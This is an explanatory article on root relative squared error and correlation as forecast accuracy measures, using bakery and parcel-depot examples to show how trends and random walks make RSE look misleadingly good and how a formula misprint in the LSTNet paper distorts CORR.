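# Root Relative Squared Error and Correlation as Measures of Forecast Accuracy, and Why They Mislead on Non-Stationary Series

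## What is needed to score a forecast, and what does it mean for a series to be non-stationary?

A forecast accuracy measure summarizes in one number how far a set of forecasts was from the values that later occurred. Root relative squared error (RSE) compares a forecast's squared error with that of always guessing the mean, and the empirical correlation coefficient (CORR) measures how closely forecasts and outcomes move together. Both allow comparison between quantities in different units, and both became standard in one line of machine-learning research after 2018. Both can also give a poor forecast a good score when the quantity has a trend or drifts without settling around any level, partly because of how forecasters compute the score and partly because of the data they use.

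### Data, origins and errors

A time series, or series, is a list of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a city's electricity use each hour. To test a forecasting method, researchers fit it to the earlier part of the series, the training data, and hold back the later part, the test window, for scoring. They have to split the series in time order because a real forecaster would not have seen the later values.

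The forecast origin is the last observation available to the method when it makes a forecast, and the horizon is the number of time steps from there to the target date. Suppose the training data end in December and the test window is the next twelve months. With a fixed origin, the researcher makes all twelve forecasts from December, so the horizon grows from one month to twelve. With a rolling origin, the researcher forecasts January from December, then adds the true January figure to the data before forecasting February, and repeats this each month, so the horizon stays at one month. Scores from the two tests are not comparable. Tashman (2000) reviewed how researchers ran such tests and complained that they had never formally analysed such choices, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate and compare.

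The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. That is the convention of Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*; some business forecasters subtract the other way round, which flips the sign and changes nothing below. Take a bakery that forecasts its flour use for four days:

| Day | Flour used (kg) | Forecast (kg) | Error (kg) | Squared error (kg²) |
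|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 22 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 26 | 29 | −3 | 9 |

The plain average of the errors is −0.5 kg, which understates the misses because overshoots and undershoots partly cancel. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs before averaging: (1 + 2 + 0 + 3) / 4 = 1.5 kg. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, which brings the result back from squared kilograms to kilograms: √(14 / 4) ≈ 1.87 kg. In general, if $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast of the outcome $y_t$ and $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$ is its error, then over $n$ dates

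$$\text{MAE} = \frac{|e_1| + \dots + |e_n|}{n}, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{e_1^2 + \dots + e_n^2}{n}}.$$

Squaring errors gives large ones extra weight, which can change which forecast scores best. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, gives an example with ten months of demand alternating between 10 and 12. A flat forecast of 11 is always off by 1. A zigzag forecast that follows the alternation but is always half a unit too low has both a lower mean absolute error (MAE) and a lower mean squared error. If demand in one month jumps from 10 to 20, the zigzag forecast still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but its mean squared error is higher, 11.25 against 9.

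MAE and RMSE are hard to compare across series, though, because both depend on the scale of the data. If the bakery records its flour in grams, the MAE becomes 1,500 and the RMSE about 1,871, although the forecasts are just as good. The problem remains even when series share the same units. As *Error measures* points out, an MAE of 15 is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 units a month and poor for one that sells 30. If the errors of both products are averaged, the big seller will largely determine the result. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, raised the same worry about series with large numbers. They noted that few people had shared it, since practitioners in a 1982 survey of 145 forecasting experts chose RMSE more often than any other measure for generalising about the accuracy of methods.

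The solution is to divide the error by another quantity in the same units. The result is a pure number that is the same whether the data are in kilograms or grams, so the measure is scale-free. The choice of divisor affects how good the forecast looks. The bakery's MAE of 1.5 kg is about 7% of its average daily use but 45% of the average change from one day to the next, and both figures are correct and scale-free. RSE divides by the spread of the outcomes around their mean, while the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), a later alternative, divides by the typical step from one training value to the next. Most of RSE's problems come from its divisor, because the spread around the mean is a sensible yardstick only if the series has a mean that it stays near.

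### Stationary and non-stationary series

A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not change over time. Its mean, its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and the way neighbouring values depend on one another all stay the same. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) uses a stricter definition, which requires the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values to be the same whenever the run starts. Roughly, you could not tell when a stretch of a stationary series came from by looking at its statistical properties.

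A stationary series can still swing widely. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of the online textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, classifies two of nine real series as stationary. One is the number of lynx furs the Hudson Bay Company traded each year. The lynx population outgrows its food, collapses and recovers, but at no fixed interval, so you can't tell from the date alone where in the cycle a year falls. The other is the daily change in Google's share price during 2015. The share price itself is non-stationary, as are house sales, egg prices and beer production.

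Series can fail in several ways, and often in more than one at once.

A deterministic trend is a steady movement along a fixed path, like the balance of a savings account that receives the same deposit every month. The series' mean rises over time. If a shock pushes the series off this path, the series returns to it.

Seasonality is a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval, such as an ice-cream shop selling more every July than every January. The lynx cycle is not seasonal because its length varies.

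A series has changing variance, or heteroscedasticity, when the size of its fluctuations differs from one period to another. For example, the swings in Australia's monthly gas production widen over the years, though the series also has a trend and a seasonal pattern.

A level shift is a sudden move to a new level, as when a household's water use jumps after a lodger moves in. Econometricians treat it as one kind of structural break, which is any abrupt change in how a series behaves.

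The random walk needs more explanation. Each value is the last one plus an unpredictable step:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where the steps $\varepsilon$ are independent of one another and average zero. The running total of a gambler who bets a pound on each toss of a fair coin behaves like this. Nothing pulls the total back towards where it began. A slightly more general equation, $y_{t+1} = \phi y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, shows how much hangs on that. With $\phi = 0.9$, about 35% of a shock is left after ten steps, and the series keeps returning to zero. With $\phi = 1$ the whole shock stays in the series for good. Statisticians say that such a series has a unit root, after the value 1 that turns up when they solve the equation describing it.

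Since the steps are independent, their variances add, so after $k$ steps the variance of the distance travelled is $k$ times that of one step, and the typical distance is $\sqrt{k}$ times as large. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, applies this to 2,669 daily values of the dollar-euro exchange rate from January 1999 to August 2009. The daily changes had a standard deviation of 0.00775 dollars, an average he could not distinguish from zero, and no significant correlation with earlier changes. He concludes that the rate was an almost perfect random walk, apart from some shifts in volatility. Over four weeks of trading, or 20 steps, the typical forecast error is therefore 0.00775 × √20, or about 0.035 dollars.

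A plot of that exchange rate shows peaks, valleys and a net climb, but random walks regularly produce long stretches that look like trends and then turn without warning. Nau adds that simulated walks, where the steps are random by construction, almost always show interesting patterns. A rising line on a chart is therefore weak evidence that a series has a deterministic trend. This matters to a forecaster because extrapolating a trend adds error unless the trend is real.

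### Three simple benchmarks

A benchmark forecast is a simple forecast whose error is compared with that of a more elaborate one. Three benchmarks are common, and each is the best available forecast for one idealised kind of series.

The mean forecast predicts the average of all past observations for every future date. It is hard to beat on white noise around a fixed level, a stationary series whose values are independent of one another. Yesterday's value is then no more useful for predicting tomorrow's than any older value, and averaging the whole past cancels as much of the noise as possible.

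The naive forecast repeats the last observed value. It is hard to beat on a random walk and on series that resemble one, such as share prices and exchange rates.

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one seasonal cycle earlier, so the forecast for next January is last January's value. It is the ideal forecast for a seasonal random walk, in which each value equals the value one cycle earlier plus an unpredictable step. The naive and mean forecasts do badly on strongly seasonal data because the naive forecast always lags behind the season, and the mean is too low in the high season and too high in the low season.

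These forecasts can be hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the demand-forecasting textbook, cites a 2014 study by Morlidge in which half of the forecasts made across several businesses failed to improve on the naive one. Hewamalage and colleagues also describe the naive forecast as competitive in many settings, especially on series that behave like random walks.

The origin also affects how strong a benchmark is. The naive forecast is a flat line from a fixed origin, but from a rolling origin it updates with each new observation. On one monthly seasonal series, Hewamalage and colleagues measured an RMSE of 37.10 for the fixed version and 31.23 for the rolling one. Exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method, scored 29.93, so it beat the fixed version by 7.17 but the rolling version by only 1.30.

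Choosing the wrong benchmark matters much more on a random walk than on white noise. On white noise, the naive forecast's error combines two independent draws, the one it copies and the one it tries to predict, so its squared error is about double that of the mean forecast and its RMSE about 41% higher. On a random walk, the mean forecast's relative error has no such limit, because the series can move far from its old values. With $n$ past observations, the expected squared error of the mean forecast one step ahead is roughly $n/3$ times that of the naive forecast. After 300 observations its RMSE is about ten times as large, and the ratio grows with a longer history. For stationary series between these extremes, the naive forecast is more accurate one step ahead whenever the correlation between neighbouring values is above one half. On a series that behaves like a random walk, an elaborate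 method can therefore beat the mean forecast by a wide margin and still be no more accurate than the naive forecast.

On a pure random walk, moreover, nothing beats copying the last value except by luck. The argument is short. Any forecast of the next value can be written as $y_t + a$, where $a$ is whatever the method adds to the last observation after studying the past. The next value is $y_t + \varepsilon$, so the error is $\varepsilon - a$. The step $\varepsilon$ averages zero and is independent of the past, and hence of $a$, so the cross term vanishes when we take the expected square:

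$$E(\varepsilon - a)^2 = \sigma^2 + E(a^2),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one step. The naive forecast sets $a$ to zero and pays only $\sigma^2$. Every other forecast pays an extra $E(a^2)$, however clever the method behind it. At a horizon of $h$ steps, $h\sigma^2$ takes the place of $\sigma^2$ and the rest of the argument is unchanged. It also carries over to absolute errors, provided the steps are symmetric around zero.

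A forecaster can beat the naive forecast by luck because a test window is finite. If the steps follow a normal distribution with mean zero, a forecaster who adds a tenth of a standard deviation to the last value every day will beat the naive forecast on squared error in about 31% of 100-day windows, because the steps happened to lean upwards. Over 10,000 days the chance falls below one in a million. Hewamalage and colleagues ran several methods on a simulated random walk with a rolling origin, and the results agreed with the theory. The naive forecast had an RMSE of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest. The gaps are small because the other methods had, in effect, learned to copy the last value with a little noise.

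The result depends on its assumptions. If the steps have a nonzero average, the walk has drift, and a forecaster who knows the drift can beat the naive forecast by adding it to the last value. Nau warns, however, that when the drift is small relative to the steps, as with share prices, no finite history is enough to estimate it well. Information from outside the series could also help, as can future data included by mistake. In another simulation, Hewamalage and colleagues forecast a random walk with a method that first splits the series into slow and fast components. The method did significantly worse than the naive forecast when they split only the data available at each origin, but beat it when they split the whole series at once, including the test window.

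## What do root relative squared error and the correlation coefficient measure?

Machine-learning papers that report both RSE and CORR mostly follow the example of *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks* (Lai, Chang and colleagues, 2018; preprint 2017). That paper introduced LSTNet, a neural network that forecasts many related series at once, and scored it with these two measures.

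Lai and colleagues tested LSTNet on four datasets in different units. The first covers road occupancy, a number between 0 and 1, from 862 freeway sensors around San Francisco, and the second covers the electricity use of 321 clients in kilowatt-hours. The other two cover the output of 137 solar plants and the exchange rates of eight countries. You can't compare an RMSE in kilowatt-hours with an RMSE in road occupancy. They gave this as their reason for using RSE, which they described as RMSE scaled to be readable whatever the scale of the data. They gave no reason for using CORR, beyond calling their measures conventional.

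### The formulas and a six-day example

Apart from small changes of notation, Lai and colleagues printed these two formulas:

$$\text{RSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i,t} (y_{i,t} - \hat{y}_{i,t})^2}{\sum_{i,t} (y_{i,t} - \bar{y})^2}}$$

$$\text{CORR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\sum_t (y_{i,t} - \bar{y}_i)(\hat{y}_{i,t} - \bar{\hat{y}}_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (y_{i,t} - \bar{y}_i)^2(\hat{y}_{i,t} - \bar{\hat{y}}_i)^2}}$$

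Here $y_{i,t}$ is the outcome of series $i$ at time $t$ in the test window, $\hat{y}_{i,t}$ is its forecast, and $n$ is the number of series. A bar marks an average over the test window, taken across all the series for $\bar{y}$ and over series $i$ alone for $\bar{y}_i$. RSE is calculated by adding up the squared errors of all the series and dividing once, while CORR is the average of the correlations calculated separately for each series.

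The CORR formula contains a misprint. There should be two separate sums under the square root, one for the outcomes and one for the forecasts, and the printed version has only one. For a single series, with $n$ now standing for the number of outcomes as it did earlier, the intended formulas are

$$\text{RSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t e_t^2}{\sum_t u_t^2}}, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2\,\sum_t v_t^2}},$$

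where $e_t$ is the forecast error, $u_t = y_t - \bar{y}$ is the outcome's deviation from the mean outcome, $v_t = \hat{y}_t - \bar{\hat{y}}$ is the forecast's deviation from the mean forecast, and $r$ is the ordinary Pearson correlation.

Take the bakery again, with two more days of flour. The outcomes average 24 kg and the forecasts average 25 kg.

| Day | Outcome (kg) | Forecast (kg) | Error (kg) | Outcome minus 24 | Forecast minus 25 | Product of the two deviations |
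|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | −1 | −4 | −4 | 16 |
| 2 | 24 | 22 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 22 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| 4 | 26 | 29 | −3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 25 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 28 | 31 | −3 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The squared errors add up to 24 and the squared deviations of the outcomes to 40, so RSE is √(24/40), or about 0.775. Dividing the RMSE, 2 kg, by the standard deviation of the outcomes, about 2.58 kg, gives the same result. For the correlation, the products of the deviations add up to 54 and the squared deviations of the forecasts to 86, so $r$ = 54/√(40 × 86), or about 0.921.

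An RSE of 0 means a perfect forecast, an RSE of 1 means a forecast no better than the mean, and there is no upper limit. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The bakery's correlation of 0.92 looks excellent, but its RSE of 0.775 means that the RMSE is only 22.5% lower than if the baker had guessed 24 kg every day.

The baker could not have done that, though, because nobody knew until the sixth evening that the mean would be 24 kg. Of all the constant guesses, the mean of the test outcomes is the one with the smallest squared error, so the benchmark in RSE is the best constant forecast in hindsight. The mean forecast described earlier, which averages past observations, is a different benchmark and can do much worse. If $\mu$ is the past average, its squared errors on the test window add up to

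$$\sum_t (y_t - \mu)^2 = \sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2 + n(\bar{y} - \mu)^2.$$

If the bakery had averaged 20 kg before the test, that sum would be 40 + 6 × 16 = 136 instead of 40, and the same forecasts would score 0.42 instead of 0.775. When the series is stationary and both stretches of data are long, the two averages nearly coincide, so it hardly matters which one is used.

CORR is undefined for a constant forecast, because the forecast never deviates from its mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The naive forecast from a fixed origin is constant, so it has no CORR, even on a random walk, where it is the best forecast available.

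### Older names for the same quantities

Hewamalage and colleagues credit both measures to the LSTNet paper, but both are much older. Karl Pearson gave the correlation coefficient its familiar formula in the 1890s. In their 1984 book on classification and regression trees, Leo Breiman and colleagues judged a regression tree by its squared error relative to the squared error of always predicting the mean. Ian Witten and Eibe Frank's textbook *Data Mining* (first published around 2000) defines relative squared error and its square root, and Weka, the free software that accompanies the book, reports root relative squared error as a percentage. Unlike the LSTNet formula, Witten and Frank's takes the mean from the training data, so the two can give different values for the same forecasts, as with the bakery's 0.42 and 0.775.

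Statisticians know the quantity better in another form. The coefficient of determination, R², is 1 minus the squared errors divided by the squared deviations of the outcomes from their mean. For a single series, then,

$$R^2 = 1 - \text{RSE}^2.$$

The bakery's R² is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Hydrologists call the same formula the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, after Eamonn Nash and John Sutcliffe, who proposed it in 1970 to judge how well a model reproduces a river's flow. What hydrologists have learned about it therefore also applies to RSE on a single series.

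Because R² equals 1 − RSE², the same improvement can look smaller in R² than in RSE. If a better method cuts RSE from 0.3 to 0.2, the typical error falls by a third, but R² only rises from 0.91 to 0.96. An RSE above 1 corresponds to a negative R², which surprises people who learned that R² is the square of the correlation. R² equals the squared correlation when you fit a straight line with an intercept by least squares and score it on the same data. A forecaster scoring a test window has not fitted anything to it, so the two numbers can differ. For the bakery, R² is 0.40 and the squared correlation is 0.85.

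*Regression Metrics*, a list in the documentation of PerMetrics, a software library for scoring predictions, has separate entries for R², the squared Pearson correlation and the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency. It uses RSE to mean residual standard error, which measures the typical error of a fitted model in the units of the data. Residual standard error is therefore not scale-free, and it does not compare the model with the mean forecast. Because RSE can also stand for relative squared error, anyone who finds a column headed RSE in a software printout should check which measure it is.

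### How bias, spread and correlation add up to RSE

RSE and the correlation are linked by an exact identity, and it shows what each of them measures. Call $b$ the bias, the mean forecast minus the mean outcome. Let $s_y$ and $s_f$ be the standard deviations of the outcomes and the forecasts over the test window, and let $a = s_f/s_y$, so that $a$ is above 1 when the forecasts swing more widely than the outcomes. Each error splits into deviations and bias:

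$$y_t - \hat{y}_t = (y_t - \bar{y}) - (\hat{y}_t - \bar{\hat{y}}) - b.$$

Now square both sides and average over the window. The deviations average zero, so every cross term containing $b$ disappears. The only cross term left is minus twice the covariance of outcomes and forecasts, which equals $-2r s_y s_f$. The mean squared error is therefore

$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + s_y^2 + s_f^2 - 2r s_y s_f.$$

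Dividing by $s_y^2$ turns the left side into RSE², and regrouping the right side gives

$$\text{RSE}^2 = \left(\frac{b}{s_y}\right)^2 + (a-1)^2 + 2a(1-r).$$

At the bakery, the forecasts were 1 kg too high on average, and their spread was 1.47 times that of the outcomes. The bias term is 0.15, the spread term (a − 1)² is 0.217 and the correlation term is 0.233. These add up to the 0.6 we already had. More than half of the squared error comes from bias and spread, which the correlation of 0.92 does not reflect.

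In 1988 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition that is equivalent but groups the terms differently. In the notation used here it is

$$\text{RSE}^2 = (1 - r^2) + (a - r)^2 + \left(\frac{b}{s_y}\right)^2.$$

Two of these terms are squares that the forecaster could in principle bring down to zero, so

$$\text{RSE} \ge \sqrt{1 - r^2},$$

with equality only when the forecasts are unbiased and $a = r$. Murphy's conclusion was that the correlation coefficient is seriously deficient as a measure of forecasting performance, since it captures only one part of the error.

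The lower limit has a history too. The psychologist Truman Kelley named √(1 − r²) the coefficient of alienation in 1919. It gives the typical error of the best straight-line prediction as a fraction of the error from guessing the mean, and it falls slowly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation | Lowest possible RSE |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |

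Even with a correlation of 0.9, a forecast's error is at least 44% of the error from always predicting the mean. The bakery's limit is an RSE of 0.39, about half its actual RSE. To reach it, the baker would multiply each forecast's difference from 25 kg by 0.63 and add the result to 24 kg, which changes the last forecast from 31 kg to 27.8 kg. These corrections again rely on hindsight, because they are calculated from the test outcomes. In practice the baker would have to estimate them from earlier weeks, and would gain less if the bias or the spread had changed since.

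Meteorologists call the squared correlation "potential skill", the R² a forecast would have if its level and spread were perfectly corrected. If users are going to recalibrate the forecasts, one with a high correlation and a large bias may be more useful than an unbiased one with a low correlation. This defense of CORR is weaker when users receive the forecasts uncorrected.

Adding a constant to every forecast, or multiplying every forecast by the same positive number, does not change the correlation. If a mistake adds a zero to each of the bakery's forecasts, so that the baker orders between 210 and 310 kg a day, the correlation is still 0.921, but RSE rises to 88.6.

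The two measures can also rank forecasts in opposite orders. An unbiased forecast with a correlation of 0.7, and with swings 0.7 times as wide as those of the outcomes, has an RSE of 0.714. Its RSE is lower than that of the bakery's forecast, but its correlation is much worse. A high correlation does not guarantee a low RSE, but on a single series a low RSE does guarantee a high correlation, because the correlation limits how low the RSE can be. An RSE of 0.1, for example, requires a correlation of at least 0.995.

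The condition $a = r$ means that the forecasts with the lowest RSE vary less than the outcomes. At a correlation of 0.5, they should vary only half as much. This is sensible for a baker ordering flour, since a forecaster who knows little about tomorrow should stay near the average. But hydrologists often want a model whose simulated floods are as large as real ones, and in 2009 Hoshin Gupta and colleagues objected to the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency on this ground. They proposed the Kling-Gupta efficiency, which combines separate terms for correlation, spread and bias, and rewards a spread equal to that of the outcomes.

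All of this holds for one series. With many series, the limit no longer applies to the published RSE and CORR, because RSE pools the series around one overall mean and CORR averages each series' correlation. For the exchange rates, three days ahead, Lai and colleagues report an RSE of 0.0228 and a CORR of 0.9734 for a simple linear model. At least one of the eight currencies must have had a correlation of 0.9734 or lower, so its own RSE was at least 0.229, ten times the published figure.

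### Why RSE ranks forecasts exactly as RMSE does

The divisor in RSE depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every method tested on the same outcomes, and ranking the methods by RSE gives the same order as ranking them by RMSE. If a rival forecaster lowers the bakery's RMSE from 2 kg to 1.5 kg, RSE falls from 0.775 to 0.581, and both have fallen by 25%. Lai and colleagues report that LSTNet's RSE on the electricity data was 22.2% below that of a plain recurrent network, so its RMSE was also 22.2% lower.

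The code for *MTGNN* (Wu, 2020), a later neural network tested on the same four collections, computes the divisor once, when it loads the data and before any model makes a forecast. The divisor is the standard deviation of all the test outcomes in their original units. The code's small-sample correction uses the number of dates instead of the number of data points, but this raises RSE on the exchange rates by only about 0.03%. The test outcomes, and therefore the divisor, are the same at every horizon, so if RSE doubles between 3 and 24 steps ahead, RMSE has doubled too.

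The best argument for RSE is that it ranks models on a single fixed test set in the same order as RMSE, because it divides every model's RMSE by the same spread. The extra weight that squaring gives to a few large errors may be a good reason to object to that ranking, but the objection applies equally to RMSE. Hewamalage and colleagues make a related criticism that large series still dominate small ones when a whole data set's errors are divided by one constant. CORR can rank models differently from RMSE, so a ranking by CORR needs a separate justification.

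RSE can mislead people who read it as a measure of forecast accuracy alone, because it also depends on how much the outcomes vary. On the bakery's days 2 to 5, the squared errors add up to 14, so the RMSE is 1.87 kg, slightly better than the 2 kg for all six days. But leaving out the quietest and busiest days reduces the sum of the outcomes' squared deviations from 40 to 8, and RSE rises from 0.775 to 1.32. The forecasts therefore beat the mean over all six days but do worse than it over the middle four, even though their errors in kilograms are slightly smaller there.

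Comparisons across data sets have the same weakness. Lai and colleagues' linear model has an RSE of 0.0228 on exchange rates and 0.5991 on road traffic when forecasting three steps ahead. Daily exchange rates behave much like random walks, on which no method can reliably beat copying the last value, so the lower RSE does not show that they are about 26 times easier to forecast than road traffic.

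Averaging RSE over several windows or series can even change the ranking. Imagine two forecasters and two test weeks, a calm one in which the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 kg and a busy one in which it is 10 kg:

| | RMSE, calm week | RMSE, busy week | Average RMSE | Average RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.5 kg | 8 kg | 4.25 kg | 0.65 |
| Forecaster B | 0.9 kg | 6 kg | 3.45 kg | 0.75 |

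Forecaster B has the lower average RMSE, and Forecaster A has the lower average RSE. Which forecaster is better depends on whether a kilogram of error matters as much in the busy week as in the calm one. If the aim is to limit the cost of wasted flour, it does, and Forecaster B is better. RSE and RMSE are guaranteed to rank forecasters the same way only when all the errors are divided by the same number.

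### The missing summation sign

PerMetrics' *COR* page gives the standard denominator of the correlation coefficient, which is the square root of the product of two sums, one of the outcomes' squared deviations and one of the forecasts' squared deviations. The formula printed in the LSTNet paper omits the second summation sign. Read literally, it multiplies the two squared deviations for each date and then sums the products.

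The effect is easy to see if $c_t$ stands for the product of the two deviations on day $t$, the last column of the bakery's table. The printed formula then amounts to

$$\frac{\sum_t c_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t c_t^2}}.$$

For the bakery, the printed formula gives 54/√932, or 1.77, while the true correlation is 0.921. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of $n$ numbers is at most $n$ times the sum of their squares, so the printed formula can be as large as √n, which is 2.45 for six days. It reaches this maximum when all the products are equal, for example when outcomes and forecasts both alternate between one unit above their mean and one unit below.

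The misprint changes the ranking of forecasts as well as the scale. If the baker had forecast all six days perfectly, the products would be 16, 0, 4, 4, 0 and 16, and the printed formula would give 40/√544, or 1.71, which is lower than the score for the flawed forecast. The result also depends on the length of the test window. For perfect forecasts of normally distributed outcomes over n dates, it is roughly √(n/3), or about 6 for 100 dates and 18 for 1,000.

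In their 2022 preprint, Hewamalage and colleagues reprinted the formula with the same sum missing. To show that CORR can favour a biased forecast, they compare a model that heavily overestimates (CORR 4.55) with a more suitable one (CORR 4.48). Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the most likely explanation is that they calculated these values from the misprinted formula, which could produce them on any window of at least 21 dates. Their warning about bias still holds, because adding a constant to every forecast changes neither the true correlation nor the value from the misprinted formula.

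The misprint did not affect the LSTNet results. Lai and colleagues report CORR values between 0.53 and 0.985 across all their methods. Even on their shortest test window, about 1,500 dates of exchange rates, the printed formula could reach 39 and would give a good forecast a score far above 1. They must have computed ordinary correlations and made the mistake when typesetting the formula.

The Apache Software Foundation's example code for its deep-learning library MXNet also computes both measures correctly. It computes RSE as the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of all the outcomes. For CORR, it takes the average product of the deviations in each series, divides it by the two standard deviations, and averages the results over the series. This is the Pearson correlation, with both sums in place.

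The code does not handle the case where an electricity client's meter reads zero throughout the test window. The standard deviation of that series is then zero, so its correlation and the average correlation over all clients are undefined. Some later implementations skip such series, so two researchers who score identical forecasts can get different values of CORR, or one of them can get no value at all.

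## Why does a trend or a random walk distort root relative squared error?

A trend or a random walk can greatly increase the standard deviation of the outcomes in the test window. RSE divides by this standard deviation, so the score falls towards zero even if the forecasts are no better. Hewamalage and colleagues raise this objection to the measures in the LSTNet paper. They write that scaling by the mean may work for series with little or no trend but does not scale a trended series meaningfully, and that later papers copied the measures without checking for trends.

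The size of the effect is easy to calculate if you write the variance of the outcomes in a less familiar way, as half the average squared difference between two values from the window:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2 = \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_i\sum_j (y_i-y_j)^2.$$

The average squared difference over all pairs of values is twice the variance, because $y_i - y_j$ equals $(y_i-\bar{y})-(y_j-\bar{y})$. After squaring and averaging, each deviation contributes one variance and the cross term averages zero. In a stationary series, two values a year apart differ by about as much as two values a decade apart. In a series with a trend, or in a random walk, the typical difference grows with the distance between the dates, so the variance depends on the length of the test window.

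### A steady trend

Suppose a parcel depot handles one more parcel each day than the day before, apart from random noise with a standard deviation of 5 parcels. In general the slope is $b$ and the noise is $s$. Two days $i$ and $j$ differ by $b(i-j)$ plus the difference between their noise terms. The average of $(i-j)^2$ over all pairs of days from 1 to $n$ is $(n^2-1)/6$, and half of that gives the variance of the trend. The noise adds about $s^2$, so

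$$\text{variance of the outcomes} \approx \frac{b^2(n^2-1)}{12} + s^2.$$

A forecast that follows the trend line has only the noise as its error, so its RMSE is 5 parcels however long the test lasts. The naive forecast's error combines one day's growth with two days' noise, so its RMSE is √(1 + 25 + 25), or about 7.14 parcels.

| Length of test window | Standard deviation of outcomes | RSE of the trend line | RSE of the naive forecast |
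|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 6.1 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 120 days | 35.0 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 1,200 days | 346.5 | 0.014 | 0.021 |

If the depot did not grow, the best forecast would be its constant level, with the same RMSE of 5 parcels and an RSE of 1. Over 1,200 days, the trend lowers the RSE from 1 to 0.014 and raises R² from 0 to 0.9998, although the forecasts miss by just as many parcels.

The naive forecast's error is 43% larger than the trend line's in every row. But over 12 days the naive forecast looks worse than predicting the mean, and over 1,200 days both forecasts look nearly perfect, with scores less than 0.01 apart.

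On a long window the noise hardly affects the divisor, and the trend line's RSE is close to $\sqrt{12}\,s/(bn)$, so doubling the window roughly halves the score. Even a shallow trend distorts the score if it lasts long enough. Once the series has risen by six standard deviations of the noise over the window, the trend line's RSE is below 0.5. The depot's series rises that much in 30 days.

The error ratio of 0.014 is correct, and a forecaster who has found the trend does know something that the mean forecast leaves out. But anyone could have drawn that trend as a straight line, so we learn almost nothing from the score about what the forecaster contributed beyond it. Researchers also have good reason to prefer long test windows, since a short one may reflect an unusual period. On a trended series, however, a longer window automatically improves the score.

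The same problem occurs in chemistry, in data with no time dimension. *Beware of R2* (Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler, 2015) discusses models that predict a property of a molecule, such as its solubility, from its structure. It plots one set of molecules, then adds a second set with identical errors but a different range of measured values. R² rises from 0.49 to 0.79, equivalent to RSE improving from 0.71 to 0.46, while RMSE stays the same. The paper concludes that RMSE is often the more helpful guide to a model's usefulness. A trended series covers a wider range of values as time passes, without a researcher having to collect more varied data as a chemist would.

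### A random walk

On a random walk the forecaster has no trend to find, and the score is nearly as good. Because the variances of the steps add, two values $|i-j|$ steps apart have an expected squared difference of $|i-j|\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is again the variance of one step. The average of $|i-j|$ over all pairs is $(n^2-1)/(3n)$. Half of that, for a long window, is about $n/6$:

$$E(\text{variance of the outcomes}) \approx \frac{n\sigma^2}{6}.$$

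With a rolling origin, the naive forecast made $h$ steps ahead has an expected squared error of $h\sigma^2$. Dividing one expectation by the other and taking the square root gives

$$\text{RSE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{6h}{n}}.$$

Lai and colleagues kept the last 20% of 7,588 daily exchange rates, about 1,518 days, as their test set. On a random walk of that length, copying yesterday's value gives a root relative squared error of about √(6/1518), or 0.06. This corresponds to an R² of 0.996, even though the forecast predicts no change and the series' changes are unpredictable. When the last known value is used to forecast 24 days ahead, the error is still only about 0.31 and R² is 0.91. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that R² can be almost perfect on a random walk because the forecasts follow the series.

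The scores that Lai and colleagues report for exchange rates are lower still because they pool eight currencies around one overall mean. The ratio between their scores at different horizons is more informative, since the divisor cancels. Their best score rises from 0.0184 at three days to 0.0445 at 24 days, a factor of 2.4. The formula for a random walk gives √8, or 2.8, which is reasonably close and fits their observation that the exchange rates showed hardly any repeating long-term pattern.

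The naive forecast of tomorrow's level is today's level, which is the same as forecasting a daily change of zero. Each day's error is the same whether the forecast is scored as a level or as a change. But the changes of a random walk are white noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, so scoring the change makes the divisor $\sigma$, and RSE is 1.00 instead of 0.06. The good score for the level therefore comes from its larger divisor. The score of 1.00 shows that the forecast adds nothing for anybody who already knows today's value.

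The formula is a ratio of two expectations, and the score on a single random walk can differ widely from it because some walks wander far and others stay in a narrow band. For long windows, the sample variance divided by $n\sigma^2$ follows the distribution tabulated for the Cramér-von Mises test, which checks whether data fit a given distribution. From those tables, the one-step naive forecast on 1,518 days has a median RSE of 0.074, and nine walks in ten score between about 0.04 and 0.13. One currency can therefore look three times as predictable as another when both are pure random walks. All of these scores are far below 1, so they would still impress a reader who took 1 to mean "no better than guessing".

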